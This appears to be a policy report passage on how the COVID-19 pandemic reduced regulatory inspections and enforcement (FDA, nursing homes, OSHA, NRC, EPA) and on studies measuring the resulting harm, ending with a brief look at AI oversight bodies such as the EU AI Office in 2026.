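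The FDA's domestic inspections fell from 487 to 444 in fiscal 2023, while its foreign inspections more than doubled, probably because both draw on the same investigators. The agency has a small group that specialises in foreign work and a few investigators posted to India and China, but its general pool of US-based investigators made about 72% of foreign inspections in 2019. When those investigators resumed foreign travel, they had less time for domestic plants.

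The inspection totals overstate the shortfall a little, because the FDA can accept a European regulator's report on a plant instead of visiting it. It did so about 100 times in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 times in fiscal 2023. Counting those reports as inspections would reduce the 2023 shortfall from 36% to about 29%.

### Choosing which plants to visit

The FDA's drug centre uses a model to rank plants by risk for routine surveillance. According to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, the law requires the schedule to consider how dangerous a plant's products could be, its recalls and its inspection history. The field office tells the drug centre how many visits its investigators can manage, and the lowest-ranked plants wait. The ranking doesn't cover visits before a drug's approval or visits prompted by a suspected fault.

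During the pause, the FDA treated some visits of those two kinds as mission-critical and postponed most surveillance inspections. In fiscal 2021 it made more for-cause inspections than surveillance ones, and 30% of its inspections found problems serious enough to warrant regulatory action, compared with 13% in fiscal 2019. That works out to about 110 inspections with serious findings in 2021 and 217 in 2019. The FDA made about a fifth as many inspections in 2021 as in 2019, but about half as many had serious findings.

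That is a good result for triage, but for-cause inspections follow a warning, so they can't find faults that nobody has noticed. The FDA postponed surveillance inspections, which exist to find those faults.

The postponed inspections also made it harder for the FDA to choose plants by risk afterwards. More plants had gone five years without an inspection, or had never had one, and visiting them left investigators less time for the plants with the highest risk scores. GAO told the FDA in 2021 to plan for this. In fiscal 2024 the FDA scheduled shortened inspections of some low-risk plants, and the share of planned surveillance inspections that went to higher-risk plants rose for the first time since the pandemic began about four years earlier. The backlog still influenced which plants the FDA chose.

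The FDA has not gone back to fixed intervals. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA official Ivy Sweeney told a conference that the focus on risk had kept the agency from carrying out surveillance at plants every two years. "There is less predictability about when we will come," she said.

### What remote checks replaced

As substitutes for visits, the FDA relied on foreign regulators' reports, asked manufacturers to send in their records, and inspected a few plants by live video. Before 2020 it had the legal power to demand records but had used it for only ten plants, in places covered by travel warnings. In fiscal 2021 it reviewed records nearly 600 times to support drug approvals or surveillance.

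Those reviews did not save much labour. FDA officials told GAO that they took about as long as inspections, excluding travel, and that largely the same investigators did them. If each review counts as one inspection, the agency did about 58% of its 2019 workload in fiscal 2021, when it made only 22% as many inspections. Investigators had time for other checks, so closed borders and infection risk account for much of the drop in visits. The 58% estimate is rough because it leaves out pre-pandemic desk work and records the FDA requested for more targeted reasons.

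Targeted requests were more useful. After finding toxic methanol in hand sanitiser in 2020, the FDA sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to see whether they were testing for contaminants. It later sent about 170 to makers of liquid medicines such as cough syrup, after contaminated products abroad were linked to more than 300 deaths, mostly of young children. It could block imports from a company that didn't reply or gave inadequate answers, without sending anyone to the plant.

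Video evaluations worked poorly. The FDA made nine in three years, all of foreign plants. Staff had to work at night to match Asian business hours, thick factory walls weakened the Wi-Fi, and the company controlled the camera. The FDA also had no power to make a company show a machine on video, although a company that stops an investigator from photographing one during a visit faces regulatory action.

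All ten current and former investigators whom GAO interviewed preferred in-person visits except in limited circumstances. A remote records review does not satisfy the FDA's inspection requirements, though a report from a partner regulator can, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026).

A pandemic also disrupts the partner regulators whose inspection reports the FDA uses. The FDA accepted more than 160 European reports on plants in Europe in fiscal 2020, but fewer in the next two years because regulators everywhere were inspecting less. Its use of European reports on plants in countries such as India and China also fell, from about 30 in fiscal 2021 to fewer than five in fiscal 2023.

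### Why the FDA was slow to recover

The FDA told GAO that it had too few investigators and that too many of them were new. Vacancies in its general pool of about 230 posts rose from 20 (9%) in November 2021 to 37 (16%) in June 2024. The agency hired 35 investigators in fiscal 2022, 35 in fiscal 2023 and 35 in the first nine months of fiscal 2024, but it lost 41, 40 and 24 in those periods, so hires and departures both totaled 105.

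The specialist foreign group grew from 10 investigators to 18, helped by funding for a trial of unannounced inspections. But vacancies in the overseas offices rose from one of six posts to four of seven in India, and from four of nine to seven of nine in China. China's lockdown rules led three staff to end their assignments early, and officials said that fear of future lockdowns still discouraged people from working there.

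Of the investigators who left the general pool, about 61% moved to other jobs in the FDA, often with less travel, while 29% left the agency and 10% retired. Pay explains only some of these moves, since at least 42% of those who transferred to other FDA centres received no pay rise. Officials named travel as the biggest cause. Investigators travel for between 25% and 75% of their time, and one spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China.

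Replacing an experienced investigator takes years because new ones start with domestic plants and typically need two to three years before they can inspect abroad alone. In June 2024, 36% of the general pool did not yet have that experience. Senior investigators also made fewer inspections because they were training the newcomers. A count of filled posts can therefore overstate how much inspecting an agency can do.

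Unfilled posts and unpopular trips to Asia were problems before COVID-19, but the pandemic probably made them worse. People hired in 2020 and 2021 had few chances to gain foreign experience while travel was on hold. Remote work became common in other jobs, which made a travelling job less attractive. Relying more on European reports also removed the easier trips to Europe, leaving investigators with a higher proportion of trips to India and China.

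The FDA has raised maximum pay and improved training. It has been slower to reduce travel, because every week an investigator stays at home means fewer inspections that year. Keeping up the number of inspections therefore drives out investigators the agency will need later.

### Drug inspections up to 2026

The FDA publishes a separate count that covers surveillance and for-cause inspections but excludes pre-approval inspections. *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) gave totals of 522 in fiscal 2022, 766 in 2023 and 972 in 2024. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gave a total of 1,248 for 2025.

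The latest rise in inspections is probably smaller than it looks. Foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546, while domestic ones rose from 432 to 702. The 2025 edition was the first to include plants that make medical gases such as oxygen. The United States has 1,698 of these plants, which make up half of its drug plants. If the FDA counted visits to them only in 2025, much of the domestic increase comes from adding them to the count.

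The FDA had not clearly returned to its 2019 level, even including the 156 inspections it made in fiscal 2025 to support decisions on drug applications. Adding these to the 1,248 gives about 1,400, or roughly 16% below the 1,671 that GAO counted for 2019. The categories don't match exactly, so the gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

By then the FDA faced a new cause of staff loss. In March 2025 the government proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, according to GAO. Pallone (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FDA, cites government figures showing that the agency had 4,550 fewer staff by April 2026, a fall of almost 22%. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026).

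The number of FDA drug investigators seems to have held up better than the agency's overall staffing. Sweeney (2025) gave a preliminary total of 210 in October 2025, compared with about 211 in June 2024 for the general pool and the specialist foreign group combined, assuming the two counts cover the same staff. That may still be too few, as two inspectors said the agency needed another 100 to 200 experienced investigators, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025).

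GAO's recommendation that the FDA plan for the effects of travel and workload remained open in 2026. That March, the FDA replied that it was filling vacancies and looking for ways to reduce individual investigators' workloads. Any shortfall since 2025 reflects both the after-effects of COVID-19 and deliberate job cuts, and the two can't be separated using the published totals. The fiscal 2023 figure is therefore better evidence of the pandemic's lasting effects.

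### Nursing homes

COVID-19 killed a larger share of people in American nursing homes than in any other setting, and the homes also lost most of their routine inspections. State agencies inspect the homes for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of the residents' care. These inspections, called standard surveys, cover areas ranging from staffing to medication, and each home must have one at least every 15 months.

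CMS suspended standard surveys of nursing homes in March 2020, partly to limit the time that surveyors spent in them. In August 2020 it let states resume the surveys once they had enough staff and protective equipment. *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the share of homes that had gone at least 16 months without a standard survey rose from 8% in June 2020 to 71% (10,913 of 15,295) by the end of May 2021. The May 2021 share ranged from 22% to 96% across states.

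Most of the rise came after the suspension had ended, partly because a home counted as late only after 16 months without a survey. A home surveyed in January 2020 was not late until May 2021, so the June 2020 figure reflected almost none of the pandemic's effect. But if the states had resumed surveys at full speed in August, they would have reached many of those homes before the 16 months were up.

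After states were allowed to resume standard surveys, they worked at less than a third of the minimum pace, by a rough estimate. To keep to a 15-month cycle, they need to survey about 1,000 homes a month. At that pace, they had probably done around 1,600 of the roughly 4,400 surveys completed between February 2020 and May 2021 before the suspension took hold. That leaves about 2,800 for the nine and a half months after the restart, or fewer than 300 a month.

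CMS had moved surveyors to a shorter inspection that checked only whether nursing homes were controlling infection. In June 2020 it told states to complete one at every home by the end of July or risk losing some of their emergency funding, and it later required quick visits to homes with new outbreaks. States also had to investigate serious complaints. Surveyors dropped the broad survey, which might have found bedsores, medication errors or too few nurses.

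The new inspections probably did not make up for the old ones, at least at first. HHS OIG's *Onsite Surveys of Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that states visited 31% of homes between 23 March and 30 May 2020, compared with 53% in the same weeks of 2019. By November 2020 more than 67,000 residents had died of COVID-19, almost 30% of all American deaths from the disease at that point. Giving priority to infection control was clearly reasonable, but the infection-control surveys found few faults, partly because they were narrow and surveyors spent less time on site.

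State officials reported shortages of both surveyors and protective equipment. The inspector general recommended that CMS help with these shortages, but CMS replied that it had no authority over how states allocated staff or equipment. The recommendation was closed in December 2025 without any action. A Senate committee found in 2023 that at least a fifth of surveyor posts were vacant in more than half the states. As at the FDA, the shortage of inspectors continued after the pause ended.

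### Staff moved to other work

Reassignment is easier to see in desk work, because closed borders and infection risk can't explain much of the lost work. The FDA's device centre, for example, can authorise products on less evidence than usual during a public health emergency. From early 2020, makers of COVID-19 tests, masks and ventilators sent it thousands of requests for this authorisation, and by 2022 it had authorised roughly 2,000 devices for the disease.

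Reviewers of laboratory tests bore most of the burden. For more than a year, their office largely stopped giving companies early advice on tests unrelated to COVID-19, except for some important products, and it didn't fully resume until mid-2022. These reviewers did not need to travel, so the delay came almost entirely from other work. The delay probably harmed innovation more than safety, because a test awaiting review is not yet on sale.

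Public health departments reassigned people whose skills fitted the emergency even better. American programmes for sexually transmitted infections employ contact tracing specialists, who find and notify the partners of people with syphilis or HIV, and health departments needed thousands of contact tracers in 2020. In a survey that May by the National Coalition of STD Directors, 83% of these programmes said they were deferring services or field visits, and 62% could not keep up with their HIV and syphilis cases.

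Tuberculosis programmes also lost staff to the COVID-19 response, along with laboratory machines that could test for either disease. According to WHO, new tuberculosis diagnoses worldwide fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. Reassignment caused only part of the drop, because lockdowns and fear of clinics also kept patients away. By 2022 diagnoses had reached 7.5 million, more than before the pandemic, probably because untreated patients get sicker and eventually seek help. The inspection figures show no such rebound, and factories with overdue inspections do not seek out inspectors the way sick patients seek care.

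The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, was short of staff before the pandemic. Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam in 2019, and it lost a substantial part of its workforce. To protect its core work, it had already suspended some activities, including publishing the clinical data that companies submit, which independent researchers can use to check the agency's judgements.

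COVID-19 then kept EMA busy with vaccines and treatments. The agency made an exception to publish the data on those products, but it did not restart publication for other new medicines until September 2023, nearly five years after the suspension began. The pandemic started more than a year into the suspension, so it prolonged the suspension but did not cause it. No medicine's approval depended on the publications, so they were easy to postpone. Work that lets outsiders check a regulator may be especially vulnerable to delay for this reason.

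### Workplace safety and nuclear power

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, had about 860 inspectors at the start of 2020, fewer than at any earlier point in its history. Workers then began reporting employers who did not protect them from the virus. The Labor Department's inspector general compared February to October 2020 with a similar period of 2019 and found 15% more complaints but 50% fewer inspections. This is about 57% fewer inspections per complaint, although OSHA also inspects for other reasons.

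Some of this resulted from an April 2020 policy in which OSHA told its offices to save visits for the most dangerous cases, such as deaths and high-risk hospital work, and to handle many other complaints by phone or letter. The policy protected inspectors from infection and saved their time, but it meant the agency often relied on employers' accounts of their own workplaces.

OSHA recovered faster than the FDA. Its federal inspections fell from about 33,400 in fiscal 2019 to 21,700 in 2020, then rose to 24,300 in 2021, 31,800 in 2022 and 34,200 in 2023. Congress gave it at least $100 million extra in March 2021. Its inspectors could also drive to most workplaces, so new recruits did not need the years of experience required for long foreign trips alone. The comparison suggests that the FDA's recovery was slow in good part because of the demands of its foreign work, and that an agency with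 extra money and simpler travel can return to its old rate in about three years. OSHA's totals do not show whether it returned to the complaints it had handled by phone.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the clearest example of a regulator that kept most of its inspections going. It posts at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, who normally work there every day. In 2020 they worked partly from home, monitored the plants through remote access to operating data, and went in for work that they had to do in person. The NRC largely completed that year's baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record.

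The main exception was a security exercise in which a mock attack force tries to break into the plant. The law requires one at least every three years, but because it brings many people together, the NRC replaced some with more limited inspections. The NRC also relaxed some duties, for example by letting plants exceed normal limits on working hours if too many operators fell ill.

### Sorting the cases by channel

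These cases can be sorted into the four channels in a table, but the initial loss and the slow recovery often have different causes.

| Programme | Main cause of the first loss | Main cause of the slow return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA foreign drug inspections | Physical access lost | Attrition and inexperience, partly from before 2020 |
| FDA domestic drug inspections | Physical access lost, by the FDA's choice | Investigators shared with foreign work |
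| Nursing home surveys | Duties relaxed, staff reassigned | Staff reassigned, posts vacant |
| FDA device reviews | Staff reassigned | Emergency requests continued |
| EMA data publication | Shortage from the move to Amsterdam | Staff needed for COVID-19 products |
| OSHA inspections | Access lost, duties relaxed | Few inspectors, until funding rose |
| NRC inspections | Access partly lost, some duties relaxed | Little to recover |

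No row lists leaders' attention as the main cause. Senior officials had to decide to pause inspections, but after that the work depended on whether inspectors could travel and whether anyone was free to do it. This fits theories of limited attention, which predict more trouble for new laws than for routine work. Staffing also explains most of the slow returns to normal inspections, even where something else caused the initial drop. A government could therefore reopen its borders on schedule and still have too few people to resume oversight.

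### What protected inspections

The NRC may have done better because its inspectors already worked at the plants, industry fees paid for nearly all its work, and the law set minimum requirements. Each of these explanations can be checked against the other agencies.

Resident inspectors probably helped most. Closed borders and cancelled flights matter little to inspectors who live near the plant, and because they know its normal condition, they can learn more from remote data than a stranger can. The FDA's offices in India and China offered similar but weaker advantages, but they had few investigators and struggled to keep them. Resident inspectors are also expensive. The NRC can afford them because it oversees fewer than 100 operating reactors, while the FDA oversees thousands of drug plants.

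Fees protect against a different problem, the loss of money. When Congress failed to fund the government in October 2025, the FDA kept inspecting drug plants with fees left over from earlier years, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Says Inspections Continue as Government Shutdown Drags On* (2025). Miller (2025), who heads the FDA's inspections office, listed surveillance of generic drug plants among the work that could continue because of fees. Generic drug makers' fees paid for 87 of the 210 drug investigators that month.

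The same fees did not keep investigators travelling in 2020. The FDA was already collecting them when it paused inspections, and its device centre was also receiving industry fees when it moved reviewers to emergency requests, which carried no fee. When an agency must spend money on one kind of work, that work is harder to cut permanently, but travel restrictions can still interrupt it and managers can still put other work first.

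Legal minimums have the weakest record. The 15-month rule did not stop CMS from suspending nursing home surveys. Congress also set a target for foreign food inspections that works out at 19,200 a year, but the FDA averaged only 917 a year between 2018 and 2023, less than 5% of the target, according to Flynn (2026), in *Today's Topic*. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) reported that the agency had never reached 10% of the target in ten years, and that its officials called it unrealistic but never asked Congress to change it. The health department replied that a single count doesn't measure a system that sends inspectors where the risk is greatest. That is a fair point about the number, but the agency had also fallen far short of a lower target it set for itself.

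The inspector general could say exactly how many nursing homes had late surveys because the law set a due date for each one. Nobody could produce a similar figure for drug plants without first choosing a baseline year. A testing rule for AI systems would be easier to audit after a crisis if it set a date for each test, but the dates would not provide staff to run the tests.

The NRC also had an advantage unrelated to its design, because the COVID-19 response did not need reactor inspectors. It did need the skills of council food officers, nursing home surveyors, test reviewers and syphilis contact tracers, and their ordinary work suffered. An oversight body is safer from reassignment when its staff are of little use in the emergency, which is mostly a matter of luck. Otherwise, it needs enough specialists that some can leave without stopping the work, and the FDA and most state survey agencies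 had too few even before 2020.

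## Studies of the harm done by weaker oversight

A missed inspection does harm when a fault goes unnoticed, or when a firm that expects no visit becomes careless or takes risks it would otherwise have avoided. To measure that harm, researchers have to estimate what firms would have done under normal oversight. Economists often do this by comparing places where oversight weakened a lot with places where it weakened less.

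### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose a government stops fining polluters in March 2020, just as a lockdown empties the roads. The table gives invented figures for fine-particle pollution, in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Counties | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many factories | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Few factories | 8 | 6 | −2 |

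Counties with few factories, where fines mattered less, show roughly what the lockdown did by itself. If pollution in the counties with many factories had followed the same path, it would have fallen to 8 micrograms. It fell only to 9, so the estimated effect of ending the fines is 1 microgram, or 12.5% more pollution than expected. A before-and-after comparison of the counties with many factories would miss this effect, because pollution there still fell.

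The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) calls this check a minimal requirement that does not guarantee the assumption holds. The method also measures only the gap between the two groups, so if ending the fines raised pollution a little in the less industrial counties too, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

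### Pollution after the EPA relaxed enforcement

American refineries, factories and wastewater plants measure much of their own pollution and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency, which uses the reports to find violations. On 26 March 2020, the EPA's enforcement chief announced in *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine 2020) that the agency did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring, testing and reporting if a firm could show that COVID-19 was the cause. The policy applied from 13 March to 31 August. Firms generally did not have to make up missed monitoring that was due more often than every three months, so some of the data was never collected.

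This was a deliberate relaxation of duties. The shortages the memo cited were mainly at firms and laboratories, and Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* reported that the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, had asked President Trump for such an exemption six days earlier. The agency's own capacity seems to have affected only one part of the policy. In a letter to New York's attorney general, EPA (2020) argued that it had more than 1.1 million facilities to oversee and so could not make firms wait for approval before they missed a requirement. Michigan, with fewer than 30,000 facilities, did take requests by email and had received 110 by 7 May. At that rate the EPA would have had to read about 4,000, which seems manageable.

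Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used the policy to study what firms do when they expect no penalty. They compared counties that had at least six sites on the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's list of plants that handle dangerous chemicals, to counties that had one to five. They adjusted for stay-at-home orders, the weather and mobile phone data on how far people travelled. After the memo, pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 11.8% relative to the others. The researchers associated the increase with 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths.

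The pollution result is the more convincing part. It comes from government air monitors, so missing company reports can't distort it, and the two groups of counties showed no major difference in March of 2017, 2018 or 2019. The first journal to receive the study rejected it because reviewers thought sick workers, rather than the memo, might explain the extra pollution. Persico and Johnson then removed counties that had reported COVID-19 cases before the memo and got similar results. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since tests were scarce in March 2020 and plants could also have lost staff to school closures or fear of infection. A smaller study in California, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found signs that the oil industry kept polluting at its earlier level through the state shutdown,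 but not enough evidence to say the same of manufacturing.

The EPA rejected the study. A spokesperson told Grist that the study offered "no support" for the claim that the policy had increased pollution, and that the agency had opened more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July. The agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, said that the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all" (Reilly, 2020, *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*). Later that month, he called the changes procedural and said he had not read the study (Kowalski, *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*).

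The legal limits on emissions stayed in place, as Wheeler said. But in its memo the EPA also promised to take the pandemic into account when firms broke them, and limits restrain firms less if nobody measures whether they comply. The number of cases opened means little unless it is compared with a normal year.

### Why the health estimates look too large

The estimated effect on COVID-19 is far larger than other research would predict. *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020), the first version of the study, put the rise in fine particles at 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre. *The effects of contemporaneous air pollution on COVID-19 morbidity and mortality* (Austin, Carattini and colleagues, 2023) found that one extra microgram increased same-day hospital admissions for COVID-19 by 0.8%. According to Medical Xpress (2020), an earlier version of that paper estimated that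 one microgram less would reduce new cases by about 2%. At that rate, a rise of 0.82 micrograms would add about 1.6% to cases, compared with the estimated 53%.

Infections multiply, so a small daily effect could grow. If every round of infection were 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, the gap would be around 21% after two months, or about twelve rounds. That is still less than half of 53%, and the average gap over the two months would be lower.

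The estimate for deaths is closer to other findings. A Harvard study associated each additional microgram of long-term exposure with 8% more COVID-19 deaths. At that rate, 0.82 micrograms would be associated with 6% or 7% more deaths. But a few weeks of dirtier air should do less damage than years of it.

More seriously, epidemics break the assumption of parallel trends. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (2021) explains that the number of new cases in a place depends on how many people are already infected and how many can still catch the disease, so two places where these numbers differ will follow different paths whatever their governments do. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (2021) adds that even the usual check on earlier trends can mislead in an epidemic.

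Both warnings apply here. The more industrial counties had about 359,000 people on average, compared with 47,000 in the others, and the virus probably took hold in large places first. The county data on cases began on 22 March, only four days before the memo, so there was almost no earlier trend to check. Persico and Johnson tested other samples, including one with only densely populated counties in the comparison group, but those tests can't make up for the missing weeks of data.

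The health estimates also changed substantially between versions. In the May 2020 version, one extra microgram nearly doubled daily deaths. In the July version, the more industrial counties had 19% more deaths and 39% more cases than the others, and in the published version they had 10.6% more deaths and 53% more cases. Revisions are normal in a fast-moving crisis, but these are large enough to suggest that the results depend heavily on the method and period chosen. The study is reasonable evidence that relaxed enforcement increased pollution, but weak evidence about how many people caught COVID-19 as a result.

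### Infant formula and eye drops

The American infant formula shortage of 2022 followed a gap in inspections, but other things also went wrong. The law required the FDA to inspect formula plants only every three to five years, but the agency had normally inspected them every year. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Many baby formula plants went uninspected because of the pandemic* that the FDA visited only three of the country's 23 formula facilities as mission-critical work in the first year of the pandemic, and none of the three largest manufacturers in 2020.

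FDA inspectors returned to Abbott Nutrition's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, in September 2021, two years after their previous visit. They found standing water and poor sanitation but made only voluntary recommendations. From then until January 2022, the agency received reports of four infants who had fallen ill or died after consuming powdered formula from the plant. Inspectors went back and found bacterial contamination, and Abbott recalled products and stopped production on 17 February 2022. The plant stayed closed for about four months.

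A handful of companies made about 90% of American infant formula, and supplies were already short, so parents across the country struggled to feed their children and the government flew in formula from abroad. Two of the infections were fatal, and Abbott says nobody has directly linked its products to any of them.

An inspection in the autumn of 2020 might have found the problems at Abbott's plant a year earlier. Some of them probably existed before inspectors returned in September 2021, because a whistleblower had complained about the plant by that February. But the September inspection, the best guide to what an earlier one would have achieved, did not lead Abbott to fix the plant in time. More frequent inspections would have helped only if the FDA had also acted more firmly on what it found.

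Several other failures had little to do with missed inspections. According to HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*, the FDA took more than 15 months to address the February 2021 complaint because it had not made anyone clearly responsible for handling whistleblower complaints. Senior leaders did not learn of a second complaint, from October 2021, for nearly four months. The agency also had no deadline for starting urgent inspections, and one began 102 days after a complaint arrived. A travel ban doesn't explain these delays, because routine domestic inspections had restarted in July 2021.

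The agency's internal review, FDA (2022), found that mailed copies of a complaint never reached the officials they were addressed to. Delivery companies also delayed some samples from the plant. The review did attribute one delay to the pandemic, because COVID-19 cases at the factory postponed the inspectors' visit. The FDA could not review documents instead, because it had no power to demand records remotely from many food companies, though it could do so from drug manufacturers.

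The pandemic may also have slowed the handling of complaints, because busy officials miss things. The inspector general recommended that the FDA train other staff to do its national complaint coordinator's work, which suggests that too much depended on one post. But neither investigation measured how much time COVID-19 had taken from complaint handling, and both put more weight on missing procedures and outdated data systems. By April 2026, the FDA had dealt with eight of the inspector general's nine recommendations, including one for a procedure to choose and schedule urgent inspections in future health emergencies.

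The evidence for blaming the pandemic is weaker for the contaminated eye drops. By May 2023, 81 patients in 18 states had been infected, of whom four had died and 14 had lost vision. The FDA had never inspected the Indian factory before the outbreak. It did not have to inspect it before the drops went on sale, because products of this kind do not need its approval. The pandemic may have delayed a first routine visit, but the FDA also left many foreign plants uninspected in normal years.

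### Fraud after the FBI moved its agents

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI moved investigators to counterterrorism, which isolates the effect of reassigning staff to an emergency better than the EPA's policy or the formula shortage does. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Shift Crimps White-Collar Crime Probes* reported a former supervisor's estimate that the bureau's Los Angeles office had cut the number of agents on white-collar crime, public corruption and related work by nearly 60%. Prosecutors said they often had to put investigations on hold while agents took temporary terrorism assignments. An FBI official replied that the bureau was not turning away any big cases. According to TRAC, the bureau's total number of agents rose from 11,097 in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012, so the cut came from a change in priorities.

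Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, used difference-in-differences to test whether the FBI's shift towards counterterrorism led to more crime. The shift was greatest in areas with larger Muslim populations, so Nguyen used the Muslim share of the population to measure how much each area was affected. Field offices that shifted further referred significantly fewer white-collar cases for prosecution, and their areas had significantly larger increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions.

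The fall in cases alone is weak evidence about crime, because a bureau that investigates less will find less fraud even if the amount of fraud stays the same. The increase in fraud is the more important finding, and it may understate the harm if weaker enforcement also let more fraud go unnoticed. The study's main weakness is that Muslim Americans live disproportionately in large metropolitan areas, which also have more banks and traders, so fraud might have grown faster there anyway after the stock market fell in the early 2000s. The study is still good evidence that diverting investigators can increase crime, and of these cases it is the most similar to a pandemic that pulls specialists into other work.

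A similar diversion happened in 2025. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reported that the US government moved about 25,000 federal agents to immigration enforcement that year, while tax fraud investigations fell by 63% and fines for money laundering violations by 54%. These figures show how much enforcement can fall in a year, but not yet whether fraud has increased.

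### Savings banks without examiners

The best evidence on the effects of losing staff comes from savings banks, which took deposits and lent mostly for housing. A regional office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised those in Texas and four neighbouring states. In 1983 it moved to Dallas after a long campaign by politicians and businesses. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department refused to move, and that most of the other 11 were junior administrators. Two field agents were left to monitor almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

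*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares these savings banks with others that followed identical rules but kept their examiners. The affected banks made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality forms of capital, the funds meant to absorb losses. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent banks. An earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), reports that the extra risk taking stopped about two years later, when supervisors brought in examiners from other parts of the country.

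In studies like this one, a weak economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time, an objection Manela (2018) raised as a discussant in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. Texas had an oil crash in the mid-1980s, but examiners left because of an office move unrelated to how risky the banks were. Kandrac and Schlusche also found none of these patterns in otherwise similar institutions under a different supervisor, although falling oil prices would have hurt those institutions too.

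### How quickly harm appears, and whether firms exploit the gap

When oversight weakens, regulators lose information first. Nost, Breseman and colleagues found in *More Permission to Pollute* that facilities carried out 40% fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Reported violations of water pollution permits fell by 20%, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from cleaner water and how much from missing data. Air monitors detected extra pollution within weeks of the EPA's memo. The savings banks' risky loans built up over about two years, and the full cost came later, when the banks failed. The formula plant closed almost a year and a half after its annual inspection would normally have been due.

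It is harder to tell whether firms deliberately take advantage of weaker oversight or gradually become careless. Only 325 facilities told the EPA that COVID-19 had prevented them from reporting on water pollution, while about 16,550 filed late or not at all. Most of the missing reports were probably ordinary non-compliance that the EPA already tolerated, rather than firms taking advantage of weaker oversight. Their number was higher than in two of the previous three years, but only the fourth highest in 20 years.

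Firms with poor records seem to account for much of the harm. Of the 38 facilities that reported serious air pollution violations in March and April 2020, seven had been out of compliance for all of the previous three years. The counties where pollution rose also had more plants that the EPA had already labelled high-priority violators. Persico suggested that pollution may have risen because polluting is cheaper without penalties, or because firms that monitor less take longer to notice and repair faults. Her data fit both explanations.

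The savings banks are better evidence of deliberate exploitation, because carelessness would not normally end as soon as examiners returned. Their owners also had a strong reason to gamble, since they kept the profits if a risky loan paid off and federal deposit insurance covered much of the loss if it didn't. At the formula plant, neglecting sanitation brought little obvious gain and eventually closed the factory, so standards more likely slipped without anyone planning it. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food and drug officials, compared the plant's position to driving on a motorway after the state has furloughed its traffic police.

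The difference suggests that firms are most likely to exploit weaker oversight where cutting corners brings quick gains and much of the harm falls on other people. An AI developer that skips a safety test to release a product earlier is more like the savings banks than the formula plant. A short-staffed regulator can limit the damage by continuing to visit firms with known problems, but it has to recognise which firms those are. Abbott had recalled formula in 2010 over possible contamination with insect parts, and the FDA still did not treat its plant as mission-critical in 2020.

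## Who oversees AI in late 2026 and what a pandemic would take from them

Few public bodies check frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and in December 2026 most of those that do are new, small or dependent on companies' cooperation. The agencies that lost inspections in 2020 had decades of routine to return to, but AI testers are still hiring and writing procedures, so a pandemic would interrupt their growth as well as their work.

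### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and evaluate them. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

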